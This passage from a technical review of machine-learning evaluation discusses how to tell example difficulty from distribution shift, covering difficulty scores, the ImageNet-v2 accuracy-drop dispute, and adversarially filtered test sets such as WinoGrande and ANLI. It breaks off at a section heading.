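Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested the recovery on three image collections: CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). They took each image's difficulty from earlier work, which measured it as the average error of many models, and grouped the images into five difficulty bins. They drew a random sample from each collection and also built a harder version, made up of half random images and half the hardest of the remaining ones. They then trained a convolutional network and a simpler network on each version, repeating the process 20 times.

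| Images and network | Original training, original test | Harder training, harder test | Harder training, original test | Last score as estimated from the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.1% | 69.1% | 76.7% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10, simple | 43.2% | 26.6% | 33.8% | 33.6% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 90.3% | 80.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| FashionMNIST, simple | 78.3% | 57.3% | 75.1% | 74.3% |

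The paper's main illustration contrasts accuracies of 77% and 69% on CIFAR-10. These figures come from two networks, each tested on its own kind of data, so they don't show one network losing 8 points. On the original test set, the network with the harder training scored 76.7%, almost as high as the other. Nearly all of the 8 points therefore came from the harder test. The estimates were within 0.8 points of the measured accuracy in all six cases, including the two for MNIST.

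Training on harder images usually raised accuracy on the hardest one or two of the five levels and lowered it on the easier ones. The losses on easy images were worst when the researchers also removed the easiest images from the training data. The simple network trained that way on CIFAR-10 scored 24.5% on the original test set, compared with 43.2% after ordinary training. The convolutional network for MNIST did not lose accuracy, scoring 99.1% compared with 98.7% after ordinary training.

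The recovery worked less well when the researchers made the classes equally common among the added hard images. For the simple network on FashionMNIST, the estimate was 78.8% and the measured accuracy was 75.0%. Some classes have far more hard images than others, so balancing them changes which images a "hard" bin contains. An evaluator can guard against this by drawing a separate curve for each label, if each label has enough examples.

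Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend the area under the curve as a single-number summary, which gives every difficulty level the same weight. The convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each measured on its own test set, had areas of 78.5 and 77.2, although their accuracies were 8 points apart. Sun and colleagues prove that equal weights are the safest default when nobody knows at which difficulties two models differ. But stretching or compressing the difficulty scale changes the area, so the curve itself is better evidence.

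### Three sources of difficulty scores

#### Human viewing time

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how long people need to see an image to recognise what it shows. They chose 50 kinds of household object and used 2,500 images from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of photographs people took in their own homes. Each image appeared for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that interrupted visual processing. The viewer then picked one of the 50 names.

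Forty-two people judged each image, seven at each of six viewing durations. After discarding faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images. An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers named the object correctly. The number of wrong answers out of 42 gives a finer measure of difficulty.

By this measure, people find ImageNet and ObjectNet about equally hard. Models still do worse on ObjectNet, and the gap is wider on images that people find harder. A larger share of hard images therefore can't explain the gap. In most model families, larger versions narrowed it on easy images but hardly at all on hard ones. The CLIP models were the main exception.

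The researchers cropped every image around the object, so the scores don't measure how hard it is to find the object among clutter. Online viewers were also sometimes distracted. In a laboratory check with 12 people, accuracy after a 10-second view was nearly 100%, about 10 points higher than online. Mayo and colleagues estimate that scoring a sample from another dataset costs a few hundred dollars.

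Viewing time doesn't suit long texts, but the share of people who answer correctly can replace it. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. The accuracy of the language model Aya Expanse 32B rises from 17.8% on puzzles where all three judgments were wrong to 46.8% where all three were right. For photographs, another human score is the share of annotators who accept the label, which is central to a dispute over ImageNet-v2.

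#### Model populations and item response theory

The average error of many models is the simplest model-based score. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from psychological and educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of the examples and the ability of the models together. In its one-parameter form, the probability that model m gets example i right is

Pr(correct) = σ(θ_m − b_i), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

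where θ_m is the model's ability and b_i the example's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance on an example whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. The three-parameter form is

Pr(correct) = c_i + (1 − c_i) σ(a_i(θ_m − b_i)).

Here a_i measures how sharply the example separates strong models from weak ones, and c_i is the chance that a very weak model gets it right, for instance by guessing.

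Sun and colleagues prefer IRT to a plain failure rate because they want difficulty to depend on which models fail as well as how many. But if every model answers every question the same number of times, the one-parameter form of IRT gives two questions with the same failure rate the same difficulty, whichever models failed. It is more useful when different models have answered different questions, because it can put all the questions on one scale.

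Item response theory can put a diagnostic set on the same difficulty scale as the original set. The evaluator estimates the models' abilities from the original set, holds them fixed, and then estimates the difficulty of each diagnostic example from the same models' answers to it. Sun and colleagues score newly written questions this way. For most of their benchmarks they use 12 language models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, and they report that the estimates are stable when they leave out one model at a time.

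#### Ensemble confusion

Şimşek and colleagues use a score that needs neither people nor labels. They train several networks of the same type on the original data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. At each training epoch t, they average the probabilities that the networks give to each label y for an image x. If the average is p_t(y|x), its entropy is

s_t(x) = −Σ_y p_t(y|x) log p_t(y|x).

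The confusion score is the mean of s_t(x) over all epochs. It is near zero if the networks predict the same label with high confidence from early in training, and it approaches log 10, about 2.3, if their average prediction stays evenly spread over the ten labels.

The mean score is 0.357 for CIFAR-10's test images, 0.550 for CIFAR-10.1 and 0.538 for CIFAR-10.2. It is highest, at 0.640, for CINIC-10, which Miller and colleagues describe as CIFAR-10 supplemented with images from ImageNet. On low-scoring images, the networks made mistakes about equally often in all the sets. Most of the loss in accuracy came from high-scoring images.

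Şimşek and colleagues then tried to predict accuracy on the three other sets without using their labels. They sorted the images into 40 bins by confusion, took the accuracy in each bin from CIFAR-10, and weighted it by the bin's share of the images in the new set. This explained a large part of the drops in accuracy. The predictions were best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which has the most wrong labels.

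The predictions also depended on which epochs the scores came from. Scores from early epochs made the predicted accuracy too low, and scores from late ones made it too high. Scores from epoch 5 gave the best predictions. The loss on test images starts to rise at roughly that epoch, which is an independent reason to choose it, but an evaluator should choose the epoch before looking at the diagnostic accuracy.

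### How unfamiliar examples come to count as hard

Scores based on models' errors count gaps in the models' shared training data as difficulty, and the two-bin example shows the consequences. Suppose that people find 80% of both test sets easy and 20% hard, but half of the easy diagnostic examples contain a construction that never occurs in the training data. The tested classifier, and every other model trained on that data, gets only 60% of those right:

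| Kind of diagnostic example | Share | Accuracy | Level according to people | Level according to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, familiar construction | 40% | 95% | Easy | Easy |
| Easy, missing construction | 40% | 60% | Easy | Hard |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | Hard | Hard |

The classifier scores 88% on the original set and 74% on the diagnostic set, as before. With human difficulty scores, both sets are 80% easy and 20% hard, and accuracy on easy examples falls from 95% to 77.5%. The whole 14-point drop occurs at equal difficulty, which correctly suggests a shift. With model difficulty scores, the diagnostic set is 60% hard and the two characteristic curves are identical, so the whole drop seems to come from harder examples.

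Reweighting the model-based curve even gives the correct original accuracy of 88%. A good prediction therefore doesn't prove that the examples are hard in any sense other than being unlike the training data.

The same thing probably happens with confusion scores. High-scoring images include greyscale pictures, objects in unusual colours and planes with neither wings nor tail visible. Some of these are hard for people too, but a greyscale picture of a car is mainly unusual rather than difficult. The scores can also count images as easy when networks get them wrong. The planes over the sea that networks mistake for ships get low scores because the networks agree on the wrong answer.

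#### The same questions in different languages

Translated questions show the problem more directly, because the task stays the same while the models' familiarity with the language changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 language models 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and estimated each problem's difficulty separately for each language. The rank correlation between the difficulties was 0.670 for English and Spanish but only 0.190 for French and Telugu.

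Random error is unlikely to be the main reason for the instability, since estimates from separate halves of the models agreed strongly within each language. Poor translations could be part of the reason. Dhar and colleagues also compared each language with English after aligning the difficulty scales on the questions whose ranks varied least. They traced the instability to particular questions, so a language being harder overall does not explain it. An evaluator could use the same check to find which edits changed difficulty most in a diagnostic set made by editing original examples.

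*The Masked Advantage* (2026) instead assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language and gives each model a separate ability for each language. On the log-odds scale, model m's result on question i in language k is θ_mk − b_i, so subtracting its result in one language from its result in another cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability. Unfamiliarity with a language then shows up as lower ability instead of greater difficulty. This is the better choice for diagnosing shift, provided that the translations are equivalent. The data alone can't settle the choice, so a report should state whether difficulty was allowed to differ between the two sets.

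### The argument over objective difficulty

Mayo and colleagues call model-based scores "fundamentally not objective" because they depend on the training set, the architecture and the training method, and change whenever models change. Their main example is ObjectNet, which is much harder than ImageNet by model-based measures but not for people. They also warn that builders who rely on these scores may tune their datasets to the weaknesses of particular models.

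Şimşek and colleagues regard the dependence on the model as essential, because a score that ignores the model can't reflect what it can do. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) similarly shows that a network separates some pairs of image classes almost perfectly and others less well, and argues that these differences need not match human intuition or hold for another model. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) even objects to pooling many models, since a question that is easy for most of them may be hard for the one under test. But a diagnosis would be circular if it took difficulty from the tested model alone.

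Model-based scores are also easy to obtain and often predict accuracy well. The estimates for the harder CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST sets relied on them. Human scores might have predicted accuracy less well if people and models find different images hard.

Difficulty for people and difficulty for models are loosely related. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) finds that difficulties estimated from models' answers to 500 mathematics problems generally rise with the levels that people assigned, with exceptions such as the easiest geometry problems. In Mayo and colleagues' data, when people need to view an image for longer, a network also learns it later and can be made to misclassify it with a smaller alteration. But three model-based measures together identified which of three viewing-time groups an image belonged to only 47.7% of the time.

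Strong models can do well on examples that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of models that mark short written answers, finds no reliable link between how well human markers agree on a question and how well models agree with them. This finding is weaker evidence about difficulty, because markers may disagree over a vague marking scheme even when the question is easy.

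Human scores are probably not fully objective either. Mayo and colleagues used household objects that participants were likely to know, but a longer look would not be enough for someone to name a tool they had never seen. The advantage of human scores is that they don't depend on the classifier's training data, so they are better for deciding whether a set is unfamiliar or hard. Model-based scores are often good enough for predicting accuracy.

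If the budget allows measuring difficulty for both people and models, the most informative examples are those that people find easy and models find hard. These examples may be unfamiliar to the models, or they may require something that this type of model lacks. A comparison model trained on target data can help distinguish between these two explanations.

Language models' guesses about how hard people would find each example are not yet a good substitute for asking people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compares such guesses with the real difficulty of exam questions. The rank correlation was 0.44 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for the newer GPT-5, and larger models did not reliably do better.

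### How stable the scores are

Retraining the models that supply difficulty scores can change an example's score. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same type of network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared several common scores. When they averaged a score over five runs and then over another five, the typical image moved by 3 to 10% of the ranking. When they split the images into an easier and a harder half, 5 to 20% switched halves. Hard images varied more than easy ones.

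Kwok and colleagues found that different difficulty scores largely measured the same thing. A single underlying factor accounted for about 85% of the variation among them, so the choice of score may matter less than the number of runs. Architecture matters for many individual images, and scores from eight well-chosen images were usually enough to tell which of two types of network had produced them. The study scored only training images, and the results may differ for test images.

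In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021), Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur reach a more favourable conclusion about prediction depth, the layer at which a network's final answer first emerges. They report that it is highly consistent between training runs and between similar architectures. The two findings are compatible, because a ranking can be stable overall while many examples near the boundary between two bins still move from one to the other.

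Such changes can make a difference in difficulty look like distribution shift. In the first two-bin example, the difficulty mix accounts for the whole 14-point gap. Suppose that 10% of the examples in each set land in the wrong bin. (Two sets of scores with that error rate would disagree on about 18% of examples, near the top of the range found by Kwok and colleagues.) The original set then seems to be 74% easy, with accuracies of 94% on easy examples and 71% on hard ones. The diagnostic set seems to be 42% easy, with accuracies of 90% and 62%. Changing the mix first now explains only about 7 of the 14 points, and the diagnostic set's lower accuracy in both bins looks like evidence of a shift that doesn't exist.

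Language models add another source of noise, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) studied a small model on 1,023 mathematics problems and called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. When they compared two repetitions with 8 to 16 attempts per problem, only 63 to 73% of the problems labeled hard in either repetition were labeled hard in both. They project that reaching 90% would take 242 attempts per problem.

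Most of this disagreement had nothing to do with training, since retesting one unchanged model with 32 attempts reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between separately trained models. The rule for combining runs also changed how many problems counted as hard. From the same five runs and 292 candidate problems, one rule selected 74 and another selected 228. Pooling all the attempts into one success rate per example and then setting the bin limits is safer than labelling each example in every run and combining the labels.

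## The dispute over why accuracy fell on ImageNet-v2

Random error in a difficulty score can also distort the choice of images for a test set. This probably happened with ImageNet-v2, a rebuilt version of the standard ImageNet test set. Every model scored lower on it than on the original. Researchers have attributed the drop to harder images, statistical bias in image selection, a weakness in the models, and images with more than one correct label.

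### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether years of tuning models against the same test images had inflated their scores. The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, with one label each. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could:

1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, and kept to a similar upload period.
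2. They showed crowdworkers grids of 48 photographs with the name and definition of a class, and asked them to select every photograph that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each one.
3. They mixed some original test images into the grids, so that the same workers judged old and new images.
4. They chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

Accuracy dropped by roughly 11 to 14 points. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

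#### Evidence against overfitting

Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into overfitting to the old test images, a change of distribution, and sampling error. Sampling error is too small to matter much, since the 95% interval for an accuracy on 10,000 images extends at most about 1 percentage point either way.

If overfitting were the main cause, recent models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest time to tune them to the old images. Progress on the old set would then bring less and less progress on the new one. The results show the opposite. Across the models,

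new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points,

so each point gained on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that this does not exclude a form of overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

### Selection frequency

The share of annotators who accept an image's label is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new test set from the same candidates, each with a different rule for using this number:

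| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Same spread of frequencies as the original images of the class | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold | Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Top | The ten images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, although all three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source. "ImageNet-v2" usually means the matched version. Recht and colleagues conclude that the models cannot generalize to images slightly harder than those in the original test set. They cannot say what makes the new images harder, but suggest small objects, unusual poses and photographic filters.

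The original images' average selection frequency did not fit this explanation. It was 0.71, lower than the matched version's, so the matched version looked slightly easier for people.

### Matching on a noisy measurement

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced the discrepancy to how candidate images were matched to the originals. Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept an image's label. If the true share is lower for most candidates than for the original images, a candidate with a high estimate is more likely to have been overestimated than an original image with the same estimate.

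Suppose there are only two kinds of image. Among annotators in general, 90% would accept a clear image and 60% an ambiguous one. The original set is 80% clear, because its builders had already filtered it, while the pool of candidates is 30% clear. With ten annotators, a clear image gets exactly eight acceptances 19.4% of the time and an ambiguous one 12.1% of the time. The share of clear images among those with eight acceptances is therefore

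- original set: 0.8 × 0.194 / (0.8 × 0.194 + 0.2 × 0.121) = 86.5%
- candidates: 0.3 × 0.194 / (0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.121) = 40.7%.

If the builder matches every original image with a candidate that has the same number of acceptances, 61% of the images in the new set are clear, compared with 80% in the original. The two sets have the same measured selection frequencies, averaging 84%, but the new set's true average is only 78%. The accuracy of a classifier that gets 85% of clear images and 45% of ambiguous ones right would fall from 77% to 69%, even though its accuracy on each kind of image is unchanged.

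More annotators reduce the bias but never remove it completely. Engstrom and colleagues show this with a simple model in which true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in the original set. With n annotators per image, the matched set is a mixture:

matched set = n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × pool distribution.

For α = β = 2, ten annotators give a set whose frequencies are 71% original and 29% pool. Forty annotators raise the original share to 91%.

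Checking the match with the same readings used to choose the examples cannot reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Judged by those ten flips, the kept coins look two-headed, and only new flips can show that they are fair. Anyone building a matched test set should therefore use one group of annotators to choose the examples and another to check the match.

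#### The remeasurement

Engstrom and colleagues collected new judgements from 40 workers per image, for all of ImageNet-v2 and part of the original test set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers screened the workers and paid them more. The workers judged original and new images in the same grids without knowing which were which, so the screening and higher pay are unlikely to explain why the new images scored 4.5 points lower than the originals, after scoring 2 points higher in the first experiment.

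The original annotations show the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. In a separate test, they chose images using some of the annotations and checked them against the rest. The readings used for choosing were 2 to 3 points too high. The original data are too sparse to estimate the corrected gap well, but Engstrom and colleagues report that the data are consistent with a large correction.

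#### The corrected gap

To find out how much accuracy the bias had cost, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted ImageNet-v2 to have the same selection frequencies as the original set:

gap = [original accuracy − reweighted v2 accuracy] + [reweighted v2 accuracy − v2 accuracy].

The second bracketed term is the part of the accuracy drop due to selection frequency. Using the new measurements directly as weights would repeat the original mistake on a smaller scale, so the paper also tries two corrections for the remaining noise.

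| Method | Gap left unexplained |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the 40-annotator readings | 5.7 points |
| The same, with the bias estimated by leaving out one annotator at a time | 4.6 points |
| A statistical model of the true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last method, selection frequency accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The three corrected figures span about 2 points, so the choice of method can shift the result by about as much as the stated uncertainty.

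The true remainder could be even smaller. Some annotators accept almost anything and others very little, which adds noise that the model doesn't include. Annotators' standards may also have changed over the years. The first annotators accepted the original images and later annotators also rated them highly, whereas the new images only needed approval from the later annotators.

The correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting. The slope of the line between old and new accuracy falls from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so gains on the old test set no longer come with larger gains on the new one, though there is still no sign of diminishing returns.

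This account is consistent with the claim that the new images are harder, and it explains how harder images got into a set that was supposed to match the old one. But attributing 8.1 points to selection frequency does not prove that difficulty, rather than shift, caused them. ImageNet's builders used a similar filter to collect the original images, so photographs that many annotators reject are probably scarce in the training data too. A low selection frequency can mean that an image is hard, that it is unlike the training images, or both.

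### Human accuracy on both sets

People who know the classes but did not learn them from ImageNet alone provide a useful comparison. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of the researchers trained themselves to recognise all 1,000 classes, then labelled 1,000 images from each set in random order. They could consult a guide they had written and 100 training images per class. They were scored on multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any valid label for the image.

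The table shows results for three networks and for the people who were least and most accurate on the original set. "Quick" images are those with a median labelling time of at most 60 seconds.

| Participant | Original set | ImageNet-v2 | Quick images, original | Quick images, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| AdvProp, trained partly on altered images | 93.6% | 88.3% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
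| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 96.2% | 92.3% |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

All five people scored within 1 point of their original accuracy on the new set, while the models lost 5 to 8 points. The new images are therefore not much harder for careful, trained people, even though more crowdworkers reject their labels. The models' accuracy also drops on images that people labelled quickly, by 7.2 points for ResNet-50 and 3.9 for FixRes. Labelling time is a rougher measure of difficulty than the controlled viewing times of Mayo and colleagues, but the drop on these images is still hard to explain by human difficulty alone.

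The study has some weaknesses. With 1,000 images per set, the 95% interval for one person's drop extends about 2 points either way. Averaging the five people narrows it less than it would if they had labelled different images. People who score above 95% also have little room to score higher on a slightly easier set. Three of the five had already reviewed labels for the test images, although they then waited six months, and the two who had not seen the images did just as well. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues point out in a later paper that it is unclear which version of ImageNet-v2 the images came from. The models' losses on the same images make it unlikely that they came only from the easiest version.

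### Why the models fall on a line

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. For the 78 with ordinary training, accuracy on the original set predicted accuracy on ImageNet-v2 almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 to two decimals). Several different causes could produce such a regular relationship.

Recht and colleagues show how difficulty alone could do so. As in the one-parameter form of item response theory, each model has a skill s and each image a difficulty τ, but the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

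accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)].

Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies on two such sets gives a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1). For example, if σ is 1 in both sets and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, a model that scored 80% falls to 69% and one that scored 60% falls to 46%.

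The same equations can describe a distribution shift. Suppose the new images are no harder, but each model's skill s drops by 0.5 on them because they are unlike its training data. The probability of a correct answer is then Φ[(s − 0.5) − τ], which equals Φ[s − (τ + 0.5)]. Every model has the same accuracy as it would if the images had become harder by 0.5. The models could plausibly lose similar amounts of skill, since those on the line all learned from the same training set. To separate the two explanations, researchers need participants with different training, such as people or models trained on other data.

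#### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use the line to judge whether a model copes with the new images better than its original accuracy would suggest. If β(x) is the accuracy on the new set that the line predicts for a model with original accuracy x, the model's effective robustness is

ρ = new accuracy − β(original accuracy).

A model that scores 80% on the original set should score 68.6% on ImageNet-v2, according to Recht and colleagues' formula. If it scores 71%, its effective robustness is the difference, 2.4 points. Raw drops are less informative because they can depend on starting accuracy. A model that falls from 80% to 75% loses less than one that falls from 90% to 76%, but part of that gap could come from their different starting points.

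An effective robustness of zero means only that a model loses as much accuracy as comparable models do. The loss may still be unacceptable, and hard images may not be the cause. A change in training can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both test sets, so Taori and colleagues recommend checking that accuracy on the new set rises too.

Most methods meant to make models more robust did not move them off the line. Networks trained on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet were less accurate on both test sets but also stayed on the line. Some models trained on much larger datasets were slightly above it, by 1.1 to 2.1 points, but another, trained on 300 million images, was 0.2 points below it.

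CLIP was a clearer exception. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models lose only about 6 points on ImageNet-v2. If the whole drop came from images that are hard for any model, CLIP should have lost about as much as other models of similar accuracy. Its smaller drop suggests that training on ImageNet accounts for some of the usual drop. The remaining 6 points could come from harder images or from labels under which correct answers count as wrong. However, the CIFAR-10.2 results showed that CLIP is not a neutral reference for every dataset.

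### Images with several correct labels

A photograph of a desk may also show a laptop, a mouse and a mug, all of them ImageNet classes. Under the usual score, only one of these answers counts as correct. Selection frequency does not reveal the problem, because the crowdworkers were told to ignore other objects, and every worker might accept "mug" for a picture dominated by the desk.

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that this accounts for most of the drop. They tested 315 models and compared three measures:

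- With one accepted label per image, the models lost about 6 to 14 points on ImageNet-v2.
- With any valid label accepted, they lost 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than 1.
- With a measure that requires a model to find all the valid labels and gives equal weight to images with one label, two labels and so on, they lost 0 to 6 points.

Anzaku et al. report that 48% of the images in ImageNet-v2 have several valid labels, compared with 16% in the original set. But the two figures come from different relabelling projects. The ImageNet-v2 labels come from their 2024 paper, *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement*, while another team relabelled the original set. The 2024 paper also cites estimates by Shankar and colleagues, who used the same reviewers for samples of both sets and found 34.4% for ImageNet-v2 and 30.0% for the original.

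Newer evidence makes the larger difference look even less likely. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole original set from scratch and found multiple valid labels on 33.3% of the images. If the ImageNet-v2 labels are more complete than the older labels for the original set, models get credit for more of their answers on the new images, and the accuracy gap shrinks for a reason unrelated to the images.

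The third measure is also hard to interpret. By the formula in the paper, a model that got all nine labels of an image wrong would still score about 98%, because it would be right about nearly all the other classes. The published scores on the paper's artificial images are around 70%, so the researchers must have calculated something else. Their conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNet-v2 also goes beyond their results, in which most models still lost accuracy. The losses of 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues measured are better evidence, since the same people judged the answers on both sets.

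#### Wrong labels

Volkov and colleagues also found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. For ImageNet-v2, they took the 6,801 images on which two strong models agreed and found that the label differed from the models' shared answer for 11.15% of them, compared with 4.74% on the relabelled original set. They estimate from this difference that at least 436 images in ImageNet-v2 have wrong labels.

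The estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which is the point in dispute. If the models make more mistakes on ImageNet-v2, some of the 436 labels are correct. The comparison also does not show that ImageNet-v2 has worse labels than the original set, because the 4.74% refers to corrected labels.

Wrong labels in the original set may still contribute to the drop by inflating the original scores. EVA-02, a leading network trained on ImageNet labels, scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones, although the new scoring accepts more answers. The detailed results imply that it gave the old, wrong label for at least a third of the images whose labels Volkov and colleagues rejected. Some of these errors may come from confusing similar species, but the network may also have learned ImageNet's labelling habits. If ImageNet-v2's labels follow those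 habits less closely, part of the drop is concept shift.

### What is settled

The drop is real, and increasing overfitting by later models did not cause it. Annotators accept images in the matched version less often than the original ones, and models do worse on such images. It is also well established that careful people lose little or no accuracy on the new set, and that models still lose several points when any valid label counts as correct.

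The size of each contribution is less certain. The 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to selection frequency cannot be added to the points recovered by accepting more than one label per image, because some images probably contribute to both. None of these papers applies both corrections together. The 3.6 points that remain after correcting for selection frequency could include further matching bias, a constant amount of overfitting, or a genuine distribution shift.

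Researchers also haven't settled whether the new images are harder or just less familiar to the models. The results for people and CLIP suggest that training on ImageNet explains part of the drop. Training networks on a large dataset collected in the same way as ImageNet-v2 would test this more directly. CIFAR-10.2 makes such a test possible for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet-v2 has only ten images per class, far too few to train on.

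## Test sets selected to defeat a model

Adversarial test sets are hard by design, whereas ImageNet-v2 was meant to match the original test set and turned out harder by accident. Builders select examples for an adversarial test set using the mistakes of a trained classifier, called the adversary model. Some filter a finished collection, removing the examples that the adversary model gets right. Others ask people to write new examples and keep those that it gets wrong. Both methods lower the scores of most models, and they lower the adversary model's score most.

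### Filtering with AFLite

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced the filtering algorithm AFLite. Their collection consists of sentences with a blank that stands for one of two people or things. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions, and others checked them and accepted 53,000. AFLite then removed questions whose answers were too predictable:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. The researchers used RoBERTa and 6,000 questions.
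2. Use this model to turn every remaining example into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. Pick 10,000 examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on their embeddings, and let it predict the labels of all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its predictions that were right.
5. Remove the 500 examples with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.
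6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 examples reach 0.75 or only 10,000 examples remain.

In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for any given example, because the others trained on it. AFLite can remove the example if at least 38 of the 50 are right. After the last round, 12,282 questions remained. In one pair that AFLite removed, a monkey loves some balls and ignores some blocks because it finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. Matching the positive adjective to the thing the monkey loves gives the answer.

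*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI with embeddings from three adversary models. The table shows accuracy before and after filtering. The models also trained on filtered data.

| Tested | All of SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
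| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's score fell 30 points when it was the adversary model used to filter the data, while the human score fell 10. The smaller training set explains little of RoBERTa's drop, since it still scored 88.3% after training on a random sample of the same size. BERT scored 9.6 points below RoBERTa when the filter used BERT's embeddings and 5.6 points below when it used RoBERTa's, which suggests that filtering with a model's own embeddings lowers its score more than filtering with another model's.

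### Writing examples against a model

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) is the best-known language inference test set written to defeat a model. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each writer a short passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. After every attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people checked the label of each successful example, and a third broke ties.

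BERT was the adversary model in round 1. In rounds 2 and 3, the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each turn, so writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used a similar procedure for reading comprehension. Its dataset, AdversarialQA, has 12,000 questions written against each of the models BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa.

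Writers who try to defeat a model also change the mix of inputs. In round 1 of ANLI, 30% of the hypotheses contain a number, compared with 4% in SNLI and about 8% in MNLI. More than half of the examples in a hand-labelled sample need outside facts or additional reasoning. Some of the extra difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliar inputs. Williams, Thrush and Kiela labelled all three ANLI development sets by type of inference in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), so an evaluator can compare accuracy on each type.

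### Selecting on chance errors

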